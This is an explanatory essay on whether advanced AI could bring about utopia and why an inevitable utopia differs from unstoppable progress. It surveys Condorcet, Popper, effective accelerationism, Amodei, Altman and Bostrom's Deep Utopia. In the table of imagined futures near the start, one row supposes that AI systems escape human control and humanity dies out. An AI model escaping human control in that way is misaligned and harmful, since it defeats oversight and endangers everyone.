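# Whether advanced AI could bring about utopia, and why an inevitable utopia is a different claim from unstoppable progress

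## What it means to call utopia possible or inevitable, and progress unstoppable

Predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) often combine two ideas. One is that much more capable AI could give people a world far better than any that has existed, with little disease or poverty and no need to work for a living. The other is that nobody can stop AI from becoming that capable. These ideas need different evidence, but people who hold both sometimes assume that a future nobody can prevent must be a good one. Whether anyone can stop AI progress depends on companies, governments and the economics of research, while whether the result would be a utopia depends partly on what makes a society good and partly on what people do with the machines.

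The English lawyer and statesman Thomas More coined the word "utopia" for his 1516 book about an imaginary island. It combines the Greek *ou* ("not") and *topos* ("place"), and More's original title was *Nusquama*, which means the same in Latin, according to CTMS Publishers' *Notes and Commentary on Utopia* (2023). The word also sounds as if it begins with the Greek *eu* ("good"). In a prefatory poem in the early editions, reprinted as Open Utopia's *Anemolius, a Short Meter of Utopia*, the island says its right name is "Eutopie", a place of felicity. The poem's author is unknown but was quite possibly More. In *Real Utopias*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright took the pun to mean a good place that exists nowhere, a fantasy of perfection, and warned that seeking perfection can get in the way of improving anything. To avoid these associations, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better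 Futures*, uses "eutopia" for a very good future that need be neither perfect nor unique, which he and Fin Moorhouse define as one with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future. Below, "utopia" is used more loosely to mean a society far better than any that has existed, possibly with faults, and possibly one of many such societies.

"Transformative AI" is a much younger term. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His more concrete definition includes AI that could do, unaided, all the work of the human scientists behind a technology that drives such a change, and AI that could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016 at roughly the cost of hiring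 people. It also includes surveillance systems or autonomous weapons advanced enough to drive the change themselves, so the change need not be welcome. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, found that most readers imagined something too small. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the jump after the industrial revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the world wars. The term is still vague, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean in practice.

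### Four claims about the futures still open

Take all the futures still open, meaning every course that events could follow from here given what people are able to do. Four claims about them are easy to confuse:

- Utopia is possible: at least one open future is utopian.
- Utopia is likely: the utopian futures carry most of the probability.
- Utopia is inevitable: every open future is utopian, whatever anyone does.
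- AI progress is unstoppable: it continues under every choice that the people able to act on it could make.

If utopia is inevitable, it is also likely, and if it is likely, it is also possible. Neither inference works in reverse. The claim that progress is unstoppable is separate from these three claims, as a small invented example shows. In each of the example's futures, AI keeps getting more capable.

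| Imagined future | Does AI progress continue? | Does it end in utopia? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared gains: machines do the dull and dangerous work, everyone has a share of the proceeds and a say in public affairs, and the arrangement holds | Yes | Yes |
| Extinction: AI systems escape human control and humanity dies out, while the machines go on improving | Yes | No |
| Rich owners: a few people own the machines, and everyone else lives on an allowance they have no means of defending | Yes | No |
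| Late war: people share the gains for thirty years, then ruin their societies in a war fought with automated weapons | Yes | No |

If these were the only possible futures, progress would be unstoppable and utopia would be possible but not inevitable. The table doesn't show how likely utopia would be, because it doesn't give the probability of each future. The future of shared gains is one of four rows, but its probability could be 60% or 1%. Utopia could also be inevitable even if people could stop AI progress whenever they liked, as long as they would build a utopia either with AI or, more slowly, without it.

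Calling a utopia inevitable also involves a value judgement, because someone has to decide whether each possible future is far better than anything before it. Two people who agree on every fact about the future of rich owners may disagree about that, especially if the allowance is generous. Calling progress unstoppable requires no such judgement, so someone who dreads AI can believe it as readily as someone who longs for it.

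In *Making AI Inevitable*, Mark Fisher and John Severini (2025) find this mixture among the people they call "transformationalists", who agree that AI will remake society but disagree about whether that will be good or bad. They argue that the question of whether AI will transform society comes logically before the question of whether the transformation will be good. They also separate a "strong" version, on which the transformation is inevitable, from a "weak" one, on which it is only likely. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge held the strong version in 1983, when he claimed to be surer that the "Singularity" (a break past which technology has changed human life beyond recognition) would come than of how it would come. The philosopher Nick Bostrom held the weak one. He named two conditions, that present trends in technology continue and that superintelligence is feasible, and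 thought both probable but neither guaranteed. Even if both hold, they support only the conclusion that the world will be transformed, and human extinction would also be a transformation.

Calling utopia possible requires more than describing an attractive society. In *Compass Points*, Wright judges proposed alternatives to existing institutions by whether they are desirable, viable and achievable. Roughly, people should have good reason to want the society, it should work and last once established, and there should be a way to reach it from here. Each test narrows the field, since not every desirable society is viable and not every viable one is achievable. Only a society that passes all three belongs among the open futures. AI bears most directly on viability, because an arrangement that once failed for lack of labour or wealth might succeed if machines supplied both. It is less clear that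 AI helps with achievability, because the machines' owners would have to accept the plan or be forced to comply.

### The premises between unstoppable progress and an inevitable utopia

An argument from unstoppable progress to an inevitable utopia needs four premises:

1. AI progress continues.
2. Humanity survives it.
3. People use its fruits well on every path that progress could take.
4. The good result lasts.

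Unstoppable progress guarantees only the first premise. In the table, the premise about survival fails in the extinction future, the premise about good use fails in the future with the rich owners, and the premise about lasting fails in the future with the late war.

Someone can be fairly confident that humanity will survive and still be pessimistic about what comes after. MacAskill, whose essays are built on the distinction between "surviving" and "flourishing", takes the rough view that humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century but that, if it does, the expected future is less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. The 10% is not a chance of utopia, because the best feasible future is a far more demanding standard than "better than any society so far".

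The premise that AI will be used well on every path is probably the hardest to defend. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues from the industrial revolution that outcomes depend less on what a technology can do than on the institutions that govern it, and gives bargaining power, the distribution of wages and market concentration as examples. This is an argument from analogy, and AI might differ from steam. But if the lesson applies to AI, no fact about AI alone could establish the premise, because the same machines would produce different societies under different institutions. *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?* finds wide disagreement about even the direction of several effects, including whether AI will concentrate or spread power and whether it will expand or reduce individual liberty.

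Some arithmetic makes the gap visible. The numbers here are invented. Grant that progress is certain to continue. Give humanity a 0.8 chance of surviving it, a 0.5 chance of using its fruits well if it survives, and a 0.7 chance of keeping the result if it does use them well:

1.0 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28

If we grant that progress is unstoppable, and so set the first number to 1, the chance of utopia is still only 28%. If the first number is 0.9, the chance falls to about 25%, so on these figures the dispute over whether anyone can stop AI changes the result by less than three points. For utopia to be more likely than not, the other three numbers, if equal, would each have to be about 0.8. For utopia to be inevitable, they would all have to be exactly 1, and the premises would also have to hold in even the most improbable futures.

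The probabilities in the calculation, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7, depend on what people do, and perhaps on how fast AI arrives, so it is misleading to treat them as fixed.

### Unstoppable by whom, for how long and at what cost

The claim "nobody can stop AI" is hard to check unless it specifies who would try to stop it, for how long, and what losses they would accept. A single company can stop training its own models tomorrow, but its competitors will carry on, so for that company the progress of the field is unstoppable. The governments of the countries where those competitors work have more power to stop it, especially if they act together. The length of time matters because a six-month pause would be easier to achieve than a fifty-year halt. People can end almost any activity if they accept large enough losses, so "we can't stop" often means "we aren't willing to accept the losses from stopping",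 which may be true but is a statement about willingness. A testable version of the claim is that no government acting alone can keep the best AI systems from improving over the next ten years without serious harm to its own economy.

Vinge left out these details when he argued in 1993 that people have so much to gain from superintelligent machines that they will stop at nothing to build them first. That is a prediction about what people will choose, whereas unstoppable progress, as defined above, continues whatever they choose. The difference hardly matters for a single competitor, since the rest would go on without it, but it matters a great deal for all of them together, because the race would end if they all chose to stop. Fisher and Severini add that belief in the strong version itself creates pressure to get there first, so the belief may help to cause the race that seems to confirm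 it. Vinge's argument is not enough to establish technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely fixes the shape of society (the AI start-up Mechanize defends a form of it).

Besides trying to stop progress, people might try to slow it or steer it. Slowing a process changes when its products arrive, while steering it changes their order, their form or how people use them. If AI will make it easier both to design dangerous viruses and to detect them, a government might be unable to prevent either but still able to get the detectors first. MacAskill separates slowing from steering in his proposals. He puts slowing the "intelligence explosion", a burst in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, under keeping options open. He puts the governance of superintelligence, the values that AI systems have and the rights they might be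 owed under steering. Progress can be both unstoppable and steerable, in which case the chances of survival and good use still depend partly on what people do. Slowing might raise those chances by giving people longer to steer, or lower them if only the more careful developers slow down.

The opportunity to do any of this may close before most people notice it. Muehlhauser suggests that the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, before most of it had happened, and he thinks AI could follow the same pattern. Any claim about which futures are still open therefore needs to include a date.

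### The idle argument

Some people conclude that if the future of AI is settled, trying to influence it is pointless. Cicero reports this reasoning in *De Fato* (Rackham's translation, 1942), a work on fate from 44 BC, where it is called the "idle argument" because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. According to the argument, a sick person is fated either to recover or not to recover, and the fated outcome will happen whether or not they call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one.

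The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate and rejected the argument anyway. Some outcomes, he replied, are simple: they come whatever anyone does. Others are tied to the things that bring them about. If fate has it that Laius will father Oedipus, it does not follow that he will do so whether or not he sleeps with a woman. If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, it does not follow that he will wrestle with or without an opponent. And if you are going to recover because a doctor treats you, fate includes the call to the doctor as much as the cure. (Cicero's example of a simple outcome is that Socrates will die on a certain day. Tim O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls this inapt, since the day depends on what Socrates does. That he will die at some time is a better example.)

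The mistake in the idle argument is the step from "you will recover" to "you would recover whatever you did". Determinism, the view that earlier causes fix every event, supports only the first claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* therefore distinguishes determinism from fatalism, the view that the future is inevitable and people are powerless to shape it. In a deterministic world, "without treatment you will die" can be true of a patient who will be treated and live.

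Not everyone agreed with Chrysippus. Epicurus thought that determinism would make effort futile, and he rejected it by supposing that atoms sometimes swerve without a cause. The sceptic Carneades argued that if a chain of earlier causes produces everything, nothing is in anyone's power. His objection is serious, but it concerns whether the patient was free not to call the doctor, and the call can save the patient's life either way.

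AI progress looks like one of Chrysippus's tied outcomes, since it comes about through people who write code, build data centres and fund the work. A good future with AI might also be tied to the work of people trying to make it safe and share its gains. A perfect forecaster could then predict utopia with certainty, but it still wouldn't be inevitable, because it would fail to arrive if those people gave up. The definition of "inevitable" therefore needs the words "whatever anyone does", and "open" has to cover any future that would follow from something people are able to do. A deterministic world has only one actual future, so without those provisos everything that happened in it would count as inevitable, including the things people worked hardest to bring about.

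## What advocates of progress have claimed in writing

The belief that history must improve is much older than AI. Nicolas de Condorcet, a French mathematician and politician, wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* while hiding from arrest by the Jacobins. The book came out in 1795, the year after he died in prison. The first nine parts cover the past. In the tenth, Condorcet predicts that equality will grow between nations and within them, and that human beings will keep improving in mind, morals and body, with lifespans that lengthen without any limit he could name. He writes that no power can halt this progress any longer, and that its speed may vary but it will never reverse unless some upheaval of nature wrecks the earth or robs people of their faculties.

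That comes close to calling utopia inevitable. Condorcet thought progress would be good as well as unstoppable because he believed that vice and oppression come mostly from error, so people behave better as knowledge spreads. If he was right, the growth of knowledge itself ensures that people use it well. He applied the same idea to the objection that healthier and longer-lived people would multiply until the food ran out. He replied that by the time that happened, people would understand that they owe future children happiness and not just existence, and would have fewer of them. Thomas Malthus wrote his 1798 *Essay on the Principle of Population* partly to rebut him.

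### Whether anyone can predict the course of history

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper claimed to refute every theory of this type. He wasn't answering Condorcet in particular. His target was "historicism", his name for the view that social science can discover the laws by which history unfolds and use them to foretell its course. The core of the argument is short:

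1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history by scientific methods.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Anyone in 1900 who had predicted the transistor in enough detail would have invented it. Popper argued more generally that no predictor, including a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results. He applied this conclusion to history only to the extent that new knowledge affects it, and he left room for conditional predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what a price ceiling will do.

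As it stands, this argument doesn't refute the claim that AI will keep improving. The transistor example is about predicting the content of a discovery, but people can expect discoveries without knowing what they will be. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held for decades, although Gordon Moore couldn't have described in 1965 the manufacturing methods that would keep it going. Vinge made the same kind of forecast when he said he was surer of the Singularity than of the route to it.

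Popper makes a stronger objection elsewhere in his book, that historicists mistake trends for laws. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, and one that has persisted for centuries can change within a decade. The improvement of AI is a trend, since it depends on investment, chips, electricity, researchers and the absence of a ban. It is reasonable to predict that AI will keep improving if these conditions hold, but the claim that it will keep improving whatever anyone does requires a further argument that nobody can change them. Extrapolating from past improvement doesn't show that.

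The claim that utopia is inevitable is harder to defend against Popper's argument. What society becomes would depend on what the machines discover and what people learn to do with it, which Popper thinks no one can predict. But an event can be unpredictable and still certain to happen, so his argument is a reason to distrust anyone who claims to know that utopia is inevitable, not a reason to think that it isn't. It is equally a reason to distrust anyone who claims to know that AI will end in ruin.

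### The dispute over the shape of technological change

Fisher and Severini think the current argument about AI is largely about history. They read prominent writers from two camps, the transformationalists and the "skeptics" who doubt that AI will live up to such expectations, and work out what each camp has to assume. The camps differ on whether non-biological intelligence is possible and people could recognise it, over what stretch of time technological predictions make sense, and whether innovation will accelerate, hold steady or stall. Fisher and Severini think the camps disagree more about these questions than about the technology, and that science can't settle any of them.

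Their leading example of the strong view is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He grants that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing rapidly and then reaching a plateau, but he thinks new technologies take over as old ones flatten, so that overall growth is exponential and endless. He traces this "Law of Accelerating Returns" from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang to a fusion of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s, which he has called our "destiny". The historian Henry Adams made a similar forecast in the 1900s. Starting from the doubling rate of coal extraction, he predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, but this had not happened when the year ended.

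Theodore Modis, whose early research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, objects that anything subject to competition eventually meets limits. He thinks the whole history of technology may be one large S-curve, with the present somewhere near its middle. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about when the curves level off. The data can't easily settle this, because an S-curve starts out looking almost exactly like an exponential, and the difference becomes obvious only after much of the growth has happened. When a standard (logistic) S-curve has reached 1% of its ceiling, the exponential it followed at first is only about 1% higher. At 10% of the ceiling the gap is about 11%, and at half the ceiling the exponential is twice as high.

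Sceptics can also misjudge where growth will level off. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected a ceiling of around 72%. Fisher and Severini report that adoption in the United States is about 92% and still rising.

Fisher and Severini treat growth as a race between bottlenecks and the innovations that overcome them. If bottlenecks grow faster, technology stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress is steady. If innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier, and the result is something like the Singularity. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, offers some evidence for stagnation. Fisher and Severini cite its estimate that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years. At that rate, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep progress constant. Transformationalists would answer that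 AI can supply the extra researchers. The main question seems to be whether it can do so faster than ideas get harder to find.

Fisher and Severini chose which texts to study and did no counting, so their study shows that this reading fits some influential writers, but not how many people in the field reason this way. They also overstate their case when they treat all three questions as beyond science. Although a law about the whole of cosmic history can't be tested, anyone can check in 2030 whether a forecast made in 2025 came true. The economist Daron Acemoglu took a similar view when he limited his estimates of AI's effects to ten years.

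### The engine that "cannot be stopped"

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement whose members want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. Its manifesto describes an engine of "technocapital", roughly the combined force of technology and markets, and says "This engine cannot be stopped." The journalist Garrison Lovely quoted the line in a July 2025 Guardian piece, which he excerpted in Obsolete's *Human level AI is not inevitable*. The line appears to come from a 31 May 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer Swarthy, which Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* places at the start of the movement.

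As a statement of unstoppable progress this could hardly be plainer, but the movement's other statements don't fit it. Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes its ambition "to maximize the probability" of a technocapital singularity, and nobody needs to raise the probability of something that is certain. In July 2022 Guillaume Verdon, an engineer then writing as Beff Jezos, and a colleague with the pen name Bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which gives the reasoning in more detail. It runs roughly as follows:

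- Matter in a flow of energy tends to arrange itself so as to capture more of that energy and turn it into entropy. Life is one result, and evolution is a special case of the process.
- Intelligence does the same job on a shorter timescale, because it lets living things spot new resources. Markets do it for a whole civilisation.
- The universe therefore favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations, and people should help the process along.

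The word "favours" here means "makes more probable", so even if the physics is right, the argument establishes only a tendency, without giving a date or ruling out setbacks. Verdon and Bayeslord also warn that over-regulation slows progress, which implies that policy can affect it. They argue that society is too chaotic for any central authority to control, but a system that chaotic is usually also hard to forecast, which should make anyone less confident about where it is heading.

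In the notes, Verdon and Bayeslord don't promise utopia, although Know Your Meme describes e/acc as the belief that AI will lead to a post-scarcity one. They want more intelligence, spread across the universe, and have "no particular allegiance" to biological life as its carrier. A future in which machines replaced people could count as a success by that standard. A contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, an online discussion, objects that what the universe does isn't necessarily good. According to the same contributor, e/acc supporters tend to respond that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. That reply doesn't address whether the outcome is good, since someone who expects to lose can still think the outcome is bad.

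Lovely answers the manifesto more directly in *Obsolete*, arguing that people make technology by choice, though under pressure from strong forces, and that they have shaped those forces before. How often they have done so is a question for historians of technology.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought these ideas to a much larger audience with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, a hostile account, describes his "techno-capital machine" as a force that will produce an "upward spiral" if nobody constrains it. Andreessen spends much of the manifesto attacking people who he thinks do constrain it. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* summarises his complaint as being that regulation has held back human ingenuity. He writes that the machine never stops, but he clearly believes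 that governments can slow it, and he compares the deaths he thinks this causes to murder.

Andreessen also writes, "We are not Utopians." He sides with what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the "constrained vision", in which one takes people as they are and expects change to come at the margin, but he adds that many marginal changes can add up to a very large one. He rejects a perfect society designed by experts, though he may well expect a utopia by the loose definition used here.

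### What the heads of AI companies promise

Dario Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, and his *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is probably the most detailed account of a good future that any AI developer has published. He thinks powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That would mean preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, cutting cancer deaths by 95% or more, and perhaps doubling the human lifespan to around 150 years.

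He becomes less confident the further he gets from laboratory science. He is optimistic about getting the new medicine to poor countries, but only hopeful about economic growth there, and he offers growth of 20% a year as a dream scenario to aim for. On politics, he sees "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace", because, unlike in the fight against disease, both sides of a human conflict can use AI. He suspects that better propaganda and surveillance may help autocrats, so people who want democracy to win will have to work for it.

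Amodei in effect rejects Condorcet's reasoning. Condorcet thought knowledge would make people better, so he expected science to lead to a good society. Amodei expects the scientific progress but treats whether a good society will follow as an open question. He writes that the basic development of AI and many of its benefits seem inevitable, but adds in the same sentence that the risks could derail everything. On this view, utopia is possible and better health is its most likely part, but the rest depends on politics.

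Six months later, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei called the progress of AI "inexorable", the product of "forces too powerful to stop". He argued that people can still change the order in which they build things, the uses they choose and the way they introduce AI to society: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He wanted to steer it through interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside an AI model. He expected AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, but bet that reliable ways of diagnosing a model's faults would take 5 to 10 years, so he wanted the diagnostic research to go faster.

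Further on, the bus turns out to have a brake that works in some conditions. If export controls on chips gave democratic countries a lead of a year or two over China, Amodei argued, they could "spend" part of that lead on making interpretability work before building the most powerful systems. If the United States and China arrived together, he thought that any slowdown would be essentially impossible. So progress is unstoppable for two rivals running level but not for one that is well ahead, which is narrower than "inexorable" suggests. (He has since called for a slower pace across the industry.)

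In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, writes that the coming changes are "unstoppable" and that the future can be almost "unimaginably great" if people embrace the changes and plan for them. He warns that most people will end up worse off than they are today if public policy doesn't adapt. He proposes taxing companies and land and giving every adult a share of the proceeds, which would make little sense if the good outcome were coming anyway. Readers can easily merge the two claims, as Fisher and Severini do when they attribute to the essay a belief in a future as "unimaginably great" as it is "unstoppable".

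Altman sounds surer about the technology in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). He begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," and expects systems that produce novel insights in 2026 and robots that can do real-world tasks in 2027. He thinks daily life will change less than readers might expect, and that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. Whole classes of jobs will disappear, but he thinks the world will get rich fast enough to consider policies that nobody could afford before. The good outcome again depends on developers first solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to act on what people really want over the long run, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available so that power doesn't concentrate. He ends by wishing that humanity will pass through superintelligence smoothly and uneventfully, which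 suggests he doesn't consider that outcome inevitable.

### Who asserts an inevitable utopia

In the table, the middle column gives the strongest claim about utopia that each text supports.

| Text | Utopia | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet, 1795 | Nearly inevitable, barring a natural catastrophe | Unstoppable |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Likely, though with grave dangers on the way | Unstoppable; part of the purpose of the universe |
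| E/acc manifesto and *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, 2022 | No promise of a better human society | Unstoppable in the manifesto, but regulation slows it in the notes |
| Andreessen, 2023 | Disclaimed, though he expects great improvement | Endless unless people constrain it |
| Amodei, 2024 | Possible; better health likely, good politics uncertain | Inevitable unless the risks derail it |
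| Amodei, 2025 | Possible | Unstoppable but steerable; a clear leader could slow down |
| Altman, 2021 | Possible if policy adapts | Unstoppable |
| Altman, 2025 | Likely if alignment succeeds and access spreads | Already past the point of return |

Condorcet comes closest to claiming that utopia is inevitable, but even he makes an exception for natural catastrophe. Among writers on AI, Kurzweil comes closest, because he sees the Singularity as the purpose of the universe. But he spends a long chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) on the dangers of the same technologies, including human extinction. Other writers on AI call the transformation unstoppable and fear it. Fisher and Severini's leading example is Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), he argues, much as Mechanize does, that technology has a logic of its own, and he expects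 the result to be almost impossible to control.

Texts like these are good evidence of what their writers claim but much weaker evidence that the claims are true, particularly when the writer sells AI or invests in it. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) pointed out that people who foretell an unavoidable technological future earn lecture fees and book contracts, while their audience gets the comfort of believing the future is already decided. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that AI companies' constant claims that human-level AI is close help make the industry's present course look inevitable. A financial interest doesn't make a forecast wrong, though. Amodei and Altman know more than most of their critics about what their next models can do, so their forecasts are better evidence about whether AI will keep improving than about what governments,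 employers and voters will do with it.

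## Thought experiments about life when nothing needs doing

Altman expects people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. It's less clear what else they would do if machines did everything better than people. Nobody has lived in such a world, so philosophers study it with thought experiments. Probably the fullest is in *Deep Utopia*, where Bostrom (2024) supposes that humanity has built superintelligence safely, governed it well and made good use of the wealth it brings, and asks what the point of human existence would then be.

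This assumes most of what an argument for an inevitable utopia would have to prove. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Bostrom says he set aside AI alignment, the politics of governing AI and the treatment of digital minds to reach the question "What then?" His book therefore gives no reason to expect that anyone will get to such a world. The book helps answer whether a society would be desirable, which was only one of Wright's three tests.

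Thought experiments suit that question because they can show whether a description of a good life is coherent, and they can expose conflicts between values that people never have to choose between in ordinary life. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) reviews Bostrom's book under the same title, *Deep Utopia*, and quotes Bostrom comparing the method to a particle accelerator, because extreme conditions let us study what our values are made of.

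### Five utopias, ranked by how much people still have to do

Bostrom's utopias form a ladder. Smith, in *Nick Bostrom’s Deep Utopia*, a review on a *Times of Israel* blog, lists the rungs in order:

| Utopia | What has changed | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and culture | Laws and customs are better, on a feminist, Marxist or some other plan | Nearly everything they do now |
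| Post-scarcity | Resources are abundant | Work to put the resources to use |
| Post-work | Machines do the jobs | Look after their own bodies, minds, homes and children |
| Post-instrumental | Machines do all that too, and teeth are clean without brushing | Nothing, except what they do for its own sake |
| Plastic | People can reshape their bodies, minds and surroundings at will | Decide what to be and what to want |

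Most older utopias go no further than the top three rows. Medieval peasants dreamed of the Land of Cockaigne, where the feasting never ends and nobody has to work. Bostrom points out that many people now have full fridges and free weekends and don't feel that they live in a utopia.

Even the later rungs don't satisfy every wish. Two billionaires who each want the world's longest yacht can't both have it, however rich society becomes. Abundance also might not last. According to Smith, Bostrom argues that comfortable people would multiply until they used up the surplus, so countries would have to work together to control population.

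The top of the ladder requires what Bostrom calls technological maturity, or capabilities close to the maximum that physics allows. He thinks human nature would then become fully malleable. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), he explains what it would take to download a skill into someone's brain. A machine would have to read the present state of billions or trillions of synapses, work out what they encode, calculate how to add the skill without spoiling the rest or changing the person's character too much, and then physically alter the synapses. He thinks this would require a mature superintelligence. Until then, the best ways to change a mind are still reading, talking and practising.

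Losing one's job to a machine is only what Bostrom calls "shallow redundancy". His solution, as Hammerton reports it, is a culture of leisure that teaches people to enjoy art, sport, nature, food and conversation. Children and retired people already live without jobs, and nobody thinks they have failed. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) describes this as the common response to worries about automation, which holds that people can find the goods of work elsewhere, often in better activities.

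"Deep redundancy" is worse, because it undermines leisure activities as well. In a post-work world, a woman who runs three times a week would have time to run every day. In a post-instrumental world, tiny robots would condition her body while she slept, so running would no longer make her fitter. She would have no reason to run unless she also enjoyed something else about it, such as the woods or the company. In a plastic world, she could get even the pleasant tiredness that follows a run without running.

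Parenting is a harder case because someone else's interests are involved. A robot might change nappies, teach and comfort better than any mother or father. In Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Ginevra Davis draws out the implication that "D.I.Y. parenting", as Bostrom calls it, would then always do the child some harm. Bostrom's answer, in the interview with Bi, is that continuing a relationship between two particular people has value. He suggests that if a perfect copy replaced a father, something would have gone wrong even if nobody ever noticed.

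That seems right about a six-year-old who loves her father, but it is less convincing about a newborn, who has hardly any relationship to continue. A couple who insist on raising the baby themselves would be putting their own sense of purpose ahead of some of the child's welfare. Parents today rarely face such a stark choice, because the robot doesn't exist.

### What people might still do

Bostrom's reply to the loss of purpose has several stages, each for people who found the previous one inadequate. According to The Independent, he calls them "five rings of defence".

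He starts with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly because they picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress. He thinks they might change their minds if they could sample what mature technology would offer. He says raw pleasure may even be the most important single ingredient of a good life, though an intellectually uninteresting one. But suppose a device keeps a man equally blissful whether his daughter visits him or stops speaking to him. Most people would think his life was missing something that more bliss wouldn't supply.

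Pleasure alone lacks a connection to an object. Bostrom tries to provide one with "experience texture", which means taking pleasure in contemplating beauty, understanding a truth or admiring goodness. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, gives the example of a person who spends eternity reading great books after the utopians upgrade their brain to that of a great critic. Plenty of scholars live roughly like this today, and people don't generally call their lives meaningless.

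Over an eternity, though, the critic might run out of interesting books. Bostrom isn't sure whether this would happen. He suggests that people could save some mysteries for later, and that humbler pleasures stay enjoyable, so the 162,330th cup of tea may be as good as one drunk a century earlier.

The number is almost certainly a joke about Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which a man called Peer edits his own mind to adore carving table legs and has finished 162,329 of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, discussed Peer in Fun Theory, a series of blog posts from 2008 and 2009. Yudkowsky didn't want a future like Peer's. He thought novelty had to involve learning something new, and Peer learns nothing from carving one more table leg. A mind that stays the same size may eventually run out of things it can learn, so in his view people would need to become more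 intelligent to keep having fun. Bostrom's tea drinker is a fair reply to part of this, since a life can contain tea as well as discoveries, but a weaker reply to someone who fears a life of nothing but tea.

Smith lists some of the activities Bostrom suggests people could do for their own sake, including sandcastles, witty banter and birdwatching. If a machine could list every bird in a wood within a second, a birdwatcher who simply likes watching birds would lose nothing, but the sightings another birdwatcher sends to a conservation survey would no longer help anyone. Davis reports that Bostrom thinks many activities people say they value for their own sake would lose some of their appeal if they stopped being useful.

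People who want something to strive for can invent a goal, which Bostrom calls artificial purpose. A golfer doesn't need to get a ball into 18 holes, but she adopts that goal along with a rule about how to achieve it. Without the rule, she could carry the ball to each hole by hand, and there would be no game. Similarly, someone living in utopia could resolve to climb Everest without asking a machine to put her on the summit, just as climbers today regard hiring a helicopter as cheating.

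Yudkowsky also thought that challenge was part of a good life. He wanted technology to replace tedious work with better work, so that people would still make an effort. But he complained that the people in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels live among machine minds so superior that human choices hardly matter, even if people still have challenges such as golf.

Alexander doubts that sport would survive at all. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could tell each weightlifter exactly how much she would lift next year, and the contest would come down to who never missed a session. If athletes had robot bodies, the richest would win. He has a point about fairness, but chess is some evidence against him. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and people still play chess and watch others play it. (They do need rules against using computers, and people to enforce them.)

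A climber might object that climbing Everest means little without the danger. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where the machines don't intervene, which is Alexander's favorite idea in the book. He asks what should happen to a climber who falls into a crevasse and shouts that she has changed her mind. If the machines rescue her, the risk was never real, but if they don't, she dies when they could easily have saved her. People would have to choose between safety and real risk, and more capable machines could not resolve their disagreement about which to choose.

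Bostrom's last reply depends on other people. If Ann wants Ben's wishes satisfied, and Ben wishes that Ann herself would do something, she has a reason to do it, and no machine can do it for her. Alexander finds this a little gimmicky when people set it up on purpose, as when Ben pledges to be sad unless Ann climbs Everest. Greenberg gives a more natural example in Clearer Thinking. A couple who ask a friend to speak at their wedding may be disappointed to learn that an AI wrote the speech, even if it was excellent.

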